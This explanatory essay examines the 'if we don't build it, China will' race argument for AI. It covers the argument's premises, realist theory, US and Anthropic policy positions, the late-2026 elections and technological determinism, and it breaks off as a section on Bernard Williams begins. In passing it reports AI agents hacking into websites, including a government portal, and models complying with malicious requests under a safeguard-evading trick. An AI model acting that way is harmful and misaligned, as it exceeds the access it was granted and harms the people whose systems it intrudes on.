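# "If we don't build it, China will": the argument that AI is inevitable and the question is which country leads

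## What is the argument that AI will be built anyway, and what does it assume?

When someone in the United States proposes slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) or regulating it strictly, a common answer is "if we don't build it, China will". This reply is the race argument. Its premise is that some country will build very powerful AI anyway, which would mean that holding back only changes which country wins. On this view, the question for policy is which country leads, rather than whether to build the technology or how fast. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave the US Senate a mild version of the argument in 2023, when he warned that regulation might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, discusses the remark in a post on the forum LessWrong.

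The "it" in "If we don't build it, China will" can mean several things, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Developers improve frontier models largely by training them on more data with more computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from advanced chips in large data centres. The need for compute limits who can build these models. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that only rich states with control of AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants could build the most powerful systems first, meaning the United States with its allies, and perhaps China.

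Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as AI that performs at least as well as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires this only in most tasks, and notes that a few people think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though the US government also uses the word for AI in general. Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that do AI research could help build better successors, which could build even better ones.

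People who fear losing the race usually fear that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this term for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination." Even a much stronger country may not achieve that. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still failed to get the governments it wanted there.

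### The five premises

Written out in full, the race argument runs like this:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whatever any one country does.
2. A rival is both trying to build it and able to.
3. Leading brings a large and lasting advantage, or prevents a large harm.
4. Restraint at home gives up the lead.
5. No enforceable agreement can restrain both sides.

Therefore, the policy question is who leads.

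The argument starts from the premise that AI is inevitable. The sentence "If we don't build it, China will" expresses that premise and the claim about a rival. The conclusion also depends on claims about advantage, restraint and agreement, which usually go unstated. Any one of these five claims could be false while the other four were true, and each failure would weaken the conclusion in a different way.

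The inevitability premise could fail even when a capable rival is working hard on AI, if the rival is doing so only because the leader is. Mateusz worries that a government AGI programme proposed to the US Congress in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project, might start the very race its backers feared, because China had given no clear sign of wanting such a programme. If so, one country's choice does affect whether anyone builds advanced AI. The claim that no single country can stop AI is also much weaker than the claim that nothing can, because the two leading countries might be able to stop it together.

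If someone is certain to build it but no rival is both trying and able to, the conclusion loses its urgency. Some country still leads, but it can spend time on safety without much risk to its position. The builder might be an ally, or the rival might lack the chips or want to use them for something else. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* raises a similar doubt about how well the race story fits China's priorities.

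The premise about advantage fails if a rival reaches the same capability soon afterwards and the leader gains little in between. Katzke and Futerman describe one way this could happen. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states can keep rough military parity through their own programmes. According to an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, American laboratories may reach superintelligence first, but Chinese ones will probably follow closely, since the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Leading would still be worth something in that case, but a government would have to weigh it against safety and cost.

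Some advocates accept that the race may have no finish line and keep a weaker form of the premise. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* retells the joke about two friends and a bear, in which one friend only needs to outrun the other. Its model is the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War, where the aim was to stay ahead at all times. This version answers the objection, published in Lawfare, that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. But it justifies less, because a contest with no end gives a country reason to keep up a steady effort, and much less reason to rush and accept dangers it would otherwise refuse.

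Whether restraint at home gives up the lead depends on the size of the lead and how much delay a given rule causes. For example, a hypothetical country twelve months ahead that adopts rules delaying it by two months is still ten months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of a likely next round of American safety rules, with outside audits and checks on where chips are, at "maybe another 1%", though this is a guess from a source sympathetic to such rules. If the delay is shorter than the lead, a government can care a great deal about who leads and still decide how fast to go.

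The remaining possibility is that both sides agree not to build. A British army memorandum of 1903 shows how easily this is overlooked. It considered a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built, and would be much worse off if Russia alone built. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. The balance therefore favoured building. The political scientist Robert Jervis reprinted the passage in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) and remarked that its author never mentioned the case in which neither side builds.

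"If we don't build it, China will" also leaves out the possibility that neither country builds it. That possibility is ruled out only if no agreement can hold. Even Pause AI, a campaign group that wants to halt AI progress, primarily asks for an international treaty that China would sign too, so the objection that China would carry on alone does not apply to its main demand.

Even if all five premises are true, the argument is incomplete, because none of them concerns the dangers of the race itself. Going from "a rival will build it if we don't" to "only the order of arrival matters" also assumes that coming second is worse than whatever extra risk comes from hurrying. Another Lowy Institute essay uses the term "suicide region" for a situation in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is even more afraid that the other will get it first. Whether that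 fear would be justified is a substantial question that "If we don't build it, China will" doesn't address.

### How critics of racing set it out

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum work from a different list. Their target is a recommendation, "AGI Racing": that a state, usually the United States, should let the goal of reaching AGI before anyone else drive its decisions about frontier AI. Racing in this sense means making speed relative to a rival the main aim of AI policy, ahead of safety and other aims. They attribute four assumptions to its advocates:

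- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Controlling AGI while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

The assumption about another actor is close to the race argument's premise about a rival. The assumptions about decisive advantage and national security together amount to a strong version of the premise that leading matters. The list leaves out restraint and agreement, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss both elsewhere. They say that a state that races avoids rules that would slow it down, and they spend a good part of their paper arguing that cooperation could work.

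The larger difference concerns inevitability. An advocate of AGI Racing can believe merely that AGI is feasible and that someone else is pursuing it. The race argument has a stronger premise, that someone will build advanced AI whatever any one country does. It is weaker in other ways, since its premises include no date and do not require the winner to dominate the world. A person could accept it because they expect the winner to gain a large and lasting economic lead that falls well short of domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not count pursuing such a lead as racing to AGI, because a race needs a goal that ends it and competing for the highest GDP has none.

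They first grant all four assumptions for the sake of argument and contend that racing would still greatly raise the risk of catastrophes that would engulf the winner too. Later they dispute two of the four, doubting that AGI would bring a decisive advantage and that other actors are racing. They base their conclusion that racing is against a state's own interest on these dangers and doubts together, and on cooperation being a workable alternative. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. Their conclusion is about national interest. The claim that an American victory would be good for the world is separate, and Mateusz complains that discussions of the race usually leave it in the background, along with the claim that a decisive advantage is attainable.

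### Three claims about inevitability

"AI is inevitable" can mean that people will build advanced AI at some point, that they will build it soon, or that they will build it in the form the leading companies are now pursuing. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the other two.

Mateusz distinguishes the claim that an AI capable of giving a superpower a decisive advantage could exist in principle from the claim that the United States can build one under present conditions, quickly enough to justify the investment. Experts disagree widely about timing, and their estimates are unstable. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined estimate gave a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that expected timelines have since shortened quickly, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade. Any such date rests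 partly on guesses about how much money, compute and regulation there will be. A forecast of early arrival is therefore weak evidence that policy could not delay AI, since the forecaster may have assumed that nobody would try.

The form AI will take is even less settled. Mateusz thinks that bounded, tool-like AI might prove more attractive or profitable than the general systems that advocates of racing have in mind. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can seek a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think that steering development towards forms that favour defenders over attackers may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do.

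The inevitability premise, read strictly, is only that someone will eventually build advanced AI, which is not enough to justify racing. If the technology is fifty years away, there is little reason to hurry, and if several different technologies could count as advanced AI, someone has to choose which one to race towards.

### Political realism

Much of the appeal of the race argument comes from political realism, the view in international relations that states must look after their own power and security because no government above them enforces rules between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, realists trace this idea to Thucydides, who thought the real cause of the Peloponnesian War was Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts its analysis of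 AI from the same premise, that without a central authority, states try to preserve their power relative to others. It adds that AI could transform the economic and military foundations of that power.

The word "relative" matters here. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the later twentieth century, held that states avoid deals from which both sides would profit if the other side might profit more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the idea into a formula for the security of country *i* facing country *j*:

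$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$$

Here $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the AI capabilities of countries *i* and *j*, and $\psi > 0$ is the weight that *i* puts on its rival's capabilities. With $\psi = 1$, a deal that adds ten units to each side is worth nothing to either, and one that adds ten to *i* and twelve to *j* is a loss of two for *i*.

The formula also gives a country a reason not to pause alone, because $m_j$ keeps growing while $m_i$ does not. With $\psi = 1$, that reason doesn't apply to pausing together, because equal reductions leave each country's security unchanged. The formula has no term for the chance that the AI escapes human control. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats that danger as more distant than defeat by a rival, and concludes that competing states will cut safety to the lowest viable level. A government that thought the danger was close and included it in the calculation could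 reach a different conclusion.

Realists also describe a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. Similarly, an AI programme that one government regards as a precaution may look to another like a bid for domination, even if it doesn't work.

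A realist can accept all this and still think racing is a mistake. Waltz's theory explains why states with different governments behave alike, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it cannot be used to develop policy. Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist, is a better source of practical advice. He valued prudence, meaning he judged an action by its likely political consequences, and he wanted states to avoid ideological crusades and seek compromises that served their mutual interests. The realist school closest to supporting a race is John Mearsheimer's "offensive realism". According to a set of MIT reading notes, he holds that states must maximise their own power to be sure of survival, but even on that view a state gains no power from an AI it cannot control.

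Katzke and Futerman base their case against racing on defensive realism, in which states put survival first. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, then China or Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip plants before the project was complete. Racing would then create the kind of danger it was supposed to remove. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, gives the general rule that a build-up is the right policy when a state's circumstances require one, but otherwise makes the state less secure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, despite their realist premises, compare a race in which several powers gamble on losing control of AI to "global Russian roulette".

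Jervis argues that a state's willingness to hold back depends heavily on how badly it would suffer if its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated has time to wait and see. Both sides in the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, "the super", were concerned with American security, but they disagreed about how much harm a Soviet lead would do. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

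## Who makes the argument, and what policies do they draw from it?

Since at least 2017, Americans have made the same argument about Chinese AI that supporters of the hydrogen bomb made about the Russians. That July, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a Washington conference that China would catch up by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The next year Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. He later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

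In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that the United States was unprepared to compete. It wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026 and to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. It opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to break their promises. But it wanted all three countries to pledge that only humans would order the use of nuclear weapons.

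In 2024 the argument turned to AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence could soon follow. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He expected the US government to eventually run AGI development. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, with long-term contracts for AI companies and top priority for their supplies.

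The second Trump administration adopted the language of a race but left private companies to do most of the building. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens with the claim that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

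On 19 November Trump took this to a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that Xi Jinping chaired. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told them the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. His usual reason, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), is that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China.

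People who accept the race argument disagree about what to do. Some want to remove rules at home so that American companies can go faster, some want to hold China back, and some want to use part of the American lead to build more carefully.

### Removing rules at home

Vice President JD Vance argued early for deregulation, telling an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Three months later the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, but that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

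This policy depends most on the premise that restraint at home gives up the lead. The Action Plan's first recommendations are about removing red tape. The administration has also tried to override state AI laws, though none of its attempts is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump has applied the argument to local disputes over data centres, warning that opposition to the centres only benefits Beijing (Hagstrom, *China 'respects' Trump's decision to refer to artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, 2026). How much these efforts protect the lead depends on how long a delay each rule or cancelled data centre would cause.

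Trump also relies on the premise that no agreement can restrain both sides, but he went beyond it when he told the leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good". Someone who believes that would oppose a slowdown even if China were certain to keep to it, because both countries would lose the benefits and avoid little harm. On this point, his disagreement with people who want to slow down is mainly about how dangerous AI is rather than about China.

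The administration wants the United States to lead mainly because it expects leadership to bring wealth and power. The Action Plan promises economic and military benefits, and Trump talks about prosperity. Vance added a political reason in Paris, where he warned other governments that buying technology from authoritarian states would put them under those states' control.

"Leading" here largely means that the rest of the world uses American technology. This helps explain why the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the administration had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Those licences would be hard to justify if the government's main fear were a Chinese superintelligence, but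 make more sense if it wants everyone, including China, to depend on American chips. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'* reports that Trump was still defending some of the sales in Shenzhen, while opposing Chinese access to the most advanced chips.

People who hold this view concede some risks. Trump told the same summit that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. At a chip factory in Arizona in December, he said that superintelligence, his administration's name for AI, "might be too super" at times, according to the transcript in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026). He has also acknowledged that some regulation may be needed, but has not said which rules he would support.

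Vance wants Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks of AI and keep the United States ahead of China (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026). But he distrusts the AI companies that ask for regulation, and called their efforts a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). The administration's main safety measure so far is a voluntary accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September 2026. It provides for internal and external auditors.

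Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, was blunter in his AI strategy of January 2026. He told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. He at least weighed both dangers. But he was writing about military systems, and a judgement that might be reasonable for logistics software or drones doesn't apply to an AI that could escape control altogether.

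### Holding China back

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He thought even a temporary advantage might be enough, because the coalition could keep adding countries until the holdouts were better off joining.

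Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the most detailed case for this policy, describing two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

Anthropic's strongest argument is about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited what they can do. AI could do that work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications on a scale that human police alone could not manage. Amodei thinks AI might make such repression permanent. If so, letting an authoritarian state lead could be a mistake nobody could correct later, which is a much better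 reason to care who wins than market share or prestige.

According to the military argument, a lead of a few months can matter even if it brings no decisive strategic advantage and the rival then catches up. Anthropic's example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

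The same example shows how a lead can alarm the other side. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while its rival had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic cites this as evidence of how far ahead the model was, but it is also evidence of a security dilemma, because anyone who sees the gap that way has a strong reason to want China to close it.

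Anthropic argues that a close race is bad for safety as well. With a rival just behind them, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments become reluctant to pass rules. Anthropic thinks a large lead would relieve this pressure and improve the chances of useful safety talks with China.

It also argues that Chinese developers probably wouldn't be careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that it matters whose models are most capable. But refusing bad requests is only one part of safety, and American companies have had trouble with other parts. OpenAI's AI agents hacked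 into several websites in 2026, including an Australian government portal, and Hürriyet Daily News mentions similar reports from other labs.

Anthropic's policy recommendations follow from its view of how China keeps up. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres. It also wants the government to support exports of American AI and act against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that these measures would hurt, so its claims about them need checking against other sources.

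This version of the argument relies most on the premises that a rival is capable and that leading brings a large advantage. It fits less well with the premise that AI is inevitable. Anthropic believes that Chinese labs stay close to the frontier only because they obtain American chips and copy American models. If that is right, how soon China builds advanced AI depends a good deal on what the United States does, and an American slowdown would leave Chinese labs with less to copy. Someone would probably still build it, but on Anthropic's account the United States is the country most certain to do so.

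Anthropic, like some other advocates, accepts that the race has no finish line and expects a continuing contest over who sets the rules and norms for AI. It admits that its estimate of the American lead, "at least several months", is uncertain.

### Spending part of the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner, despite his reputation as an advocate of racing, argued in *Situational Awareness* that a lead can also give a country time to work on safety. He thought the most dangerous period would come when AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. A country well ahead of its rivals could slow down during that period, but a two-month lead would be too short.

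In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei draws a policy from the premise that AI is inevitable. He argues that stopping is not a real option, because authoritarian countries would keep building powerful AI even if the democracies stopped. But he says the democracies could deny those countries chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build more carefully while staying comfortably ahead.

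Amodei therefore accepts most of the race argument's premises, but he can reject its conclusion because he does not agree that all restraint at home means giving up the lead.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. In September 2026 he went further and called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

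He still wants democracies to stay well ahead. A nation three years behind in AI, he writes, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But we can infer little from this comparison about a lead of six months or a year, which is the range that matters for a policy of using up the lead.

Amodei concedes more about the risks than the other advocates do. He thinks dangers from biological weapons may come soon, and serious dangers from AI acting on its own may follow soon after. If the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, he expects they will need stricter rules than the ones he now proposes.

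He also worries about what democracies would do with the technology. An army of drones could obey an unlawful order that human soldiers would refuse, in America as well as in China. He therefore wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and to stop the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. These safeguards are important to his case for a democratic lead because a country without them could stop being a democracy after winning the race.

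If the United States is only several months ahead of China, a few months of extra testing could use up most of its lead. This is why Amodei wants to hold China back first. But a government that has heard for years that its lead is vital may never find a good time to give some of it up. The three policies recommended in *2028* would all increase the lead, and none of them covers what American companies should do with it. Anthropic published its proposal for mandatory testing separately, and Congress could easily adopt the export controls without requiring the tests.

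### What changed after the November 2026 elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The result did not quickly change the rules for American AI companies, as the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. In early December, members still had no consensus on what a law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Proposals include federal safety standards, compulsory incident reports and continuous independent testing of frontier models. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

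Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would also have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Democrats have 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has shown no sign of changing his mind. Three days after the election, he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (RadarOnline, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

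Policy towards China did change. On 19 November, the day Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, his Commerce Department introduced a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In May, Anthropic had complained about this gap.

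The election probably did not cause the change. National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", and Lau and colleagues link the pressure for tighter controls to a scandal at Nvidia over suspected Chinese espionage. House leaders of both parties also supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. By December, Congress was closer to agreeing on how to slow Chinese AI than on any safety rule for American companies.

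## What does it mean to call AI development inevitable, and does that excuse building it?

Vance and Amodei want very different policies, but both assume that other countries would carry on building AI if America stopped. This assumption reflects an older and more general idea, that technology develops by a logic of its own and societies have to adapt to it. Scholars call this idea technological determinism, usually as a criticism. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defended a version of it to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025, after saying that the department where he began his doctorate considered it a straw man.

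### Simultaneous inventions

Much of the evidence for determinism comes from inventions that several people made at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876 a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), says such cases are common. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 of them and concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. Kelly (2010) goes further and suggests that if technologies converge in this way, rerunning history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

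Critics harshly criticized the list for being imprecise about what counts as the same invention, according to INSEAD Knowledge. It also includes only things that people did invent, so it can't show how often an invention became possible but nobody pursued it.

These cases do show that Bell was replaceable. If he had stayed at home that day, Gray would probably have got the patent, and Americans would have had telephones at about the same time. But the cases are weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody had been working on the telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton accounted for this when he restated the theory in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), writing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

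Governments can't do much about knowledge that has already accumulated, but they have a lot of influence over attention, because they fund research and decide what is legal. They have more influence over AI than they had over the telephone. Bell worked with one assistant, whereas a frontier model needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide and which governments can easily refuse a permit.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

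In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a more careful version of the inevitability premise, which he calls the "Technological Completion Conjecture". It states that unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that general progress keeps making neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough or people find another route to the same capability.

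On this view, banning AI research while the rest of science continued would only delay AI. Chips would keep getting cheaper and mathematics would keep advancing until some small group could do what now takes a giant company. A ban would have to become stricter over time to keep working.

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even as science continued, for example because a worldwide ban on superintelligence lasted indefinitely.

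Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't include a date, so like the bare inevitability premise, it gives a country little reason to hurry. Bostrom also acknowledges that funding can make some capabilities arrive sooner, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws and cultures in place at the time. He adds that a capability may go unused even after someone obtains it.

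### Competition between societies

Neither simultaneous inventions nor the conjecture explains why a society that disliked a technology would have to accept it. Dafoe's explanation, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), is competition. If one society adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger in war, its neighbours can copy it or risk losing their resources to it. Eventually, most of the surviving societies have the technology, including many that never wanted it. An old objection to determinism is that technology only opens a door and people choose whether to walk through, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

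This also explains why historians disagree about determinism. Those who study how particular people designed the bicycle or the aeroplane find arguments, accidents and dead ends, and conclude that things could have gone differently, while those who study change over centuries find steady trends. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He compares the first group to scientists who explain ripples by wind and thrown stones, then dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead.

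His main example is Japan, whose rulers largely gave up firearms in the seventeenth century. Their choice lasted until 1853, when Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within a few decades Japan had industrialised.

Advocates of racing can fairly take this as a warning about unilateral restraint. But the policy lasted about two centuries, far longer than anyone proposes to slow AI down. It failed because the rest of the world kept improving its weapons, which is a reason to include other countries in any restraint.

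The theory is also difficult to apply to superintelligence, because competition explains why societies adopt a technology that is already making a rival stronger, and no country has superintelligence yet. The pressure comes from what governments expect it to do. Dafoe answers that people anticipate competition and act before it reaches them, much as engineers use wind tunnels so they don't have to crash real aeroplanes. That is true, but the anticipation has to be accurate. Competition favours technologies that help the societies that own them, which rules out an AI that its owner can't control. Dafoe's theory allows for such cases, since he says a civilisation can succeed against its rivals and still fail because it can't survive in its environment.

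### What is still open

There are good reasons to think that someone will eventually build very capable AI if research continues, but it is still undecided who will build it, when, in what form and with what safeguards.

Dafoe sees "a seeming inevitability to the time window" for certain breakthroughs. The main ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment with them, so somebody was bound to find out how well they worked. He concludes that a breakthrough can't come much before computing is cheap enough and is unlikely to come much after.

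If the supply of computing power determines when frontier AI arrives, though, anyone who controls that supply can change the date. A few companies dominate it. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company selling the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chip plants depend on, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced chips. A handful of governments acting together could therefore slow everyone down, including companies and countries that did not want to slow down. This would not work forever, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computing power, and China is building its own chip industry.

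The number of capable builders matters for a similar reason. Suppose that each country or company able to build a dangerous technology decides independently, and that each has a 90 percent chance of holding back. If there are $n$ of them, the chance that all of them hold back is

$$P(\text{nobody builds}) = 0.9^n$$

If each potential builder independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that nobody builds is 81 percent with two builders and about 12 percent with twenty. "Someone will do it" is a much safer prediction about a computer virus, which thousands of people could write, than about a project that only two countries could complete. Real governments don't decide independently. One country's programme may frighten another into starting its own, but two governments can also reach an agreement far more easily than twenty can.

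People may also be able to influence the form of AI and its safeguards. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car. Researchers can similarly work on controlling AI before the most dangerous systems arrive, and Dafoe says the whole field of AGI safety rests on this hope. But he also sees good reasons to doubt that anyone can steer technology in this way. Most arguments for trying assume that someone can find two workable routes and predict where each one leads, and both are hard. Cost can also override a society's preferences. Britain kept a system of local power stations that suited its politics until around the Second World War, when it became too expensive and the country moved towards a national grid.

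Dafoe responds to the complaint that calling AGI inevitable denies citizens a say in what AI becomes. He argues that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of which parts they can change. This is good advice, but it is also a reason not to treat AI as one inevitable thing. If a government can still change the safeguards, "China will build it anyway" is no reason to neglect them.

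### How belief in inevitability can help bring AI about

In 1948 Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and all withdraw their money. The belief that AI is inevitable could work the same way, though this belief might be partly true to begin with.

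Claims that AI is inevitable could help bring it about by attracting investment. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises of AGI make the future seem unavoidable and the chance to take part seem short-lived, so investors hurry to fund the companies making the promises. The promises are hard to disprove because they concern a vague and distant future. The paper is a theoretical study of what AGI's promoters have said, and it does not measure how much money their claims attracted. Investors also had more ordinary reasons to put money into AI, such as products that people paid for. Belsunces Gonçalves doubts that AGI is feasible at all, but the argument that hype speeds up its development is stronger if it is feasible, because the investment could then bring AGI years closer instead of being wasted.

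Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, also points out that when American companies tell Washington that the leader in AI will dominate the world, people in Beijing hear it too. If China's leaders believed it, they would have good reason to catch up as fast as possible or to stop American AI by force, perhaps by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Their response would then seem to prove the companies right. Werner herself believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage. But her argument depends on Chinese leaders acting on American rhetoric, and they may have learned more from American products and export controls. She also doesn't show how much of the danger she describes had already come about.

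Voters who think a technology is coming whatever they do have no reason to argue about whether they want it. Dotson (2015) studies how citizens come to see technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and writes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic side to technological determinism. A legislature that thinks AI is inevitable may never vote on whether to allow it, and the lack of a vote then looks like more evidence that nobody could have stopped AI.

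None of this proves that AI would stop if people ceased to believe in it. China's government might want superintelligence whatever Americans said.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Even if someone will build superintelligence whatever I do, it doesn't follow that it's permissible for me to build it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example of this problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973).

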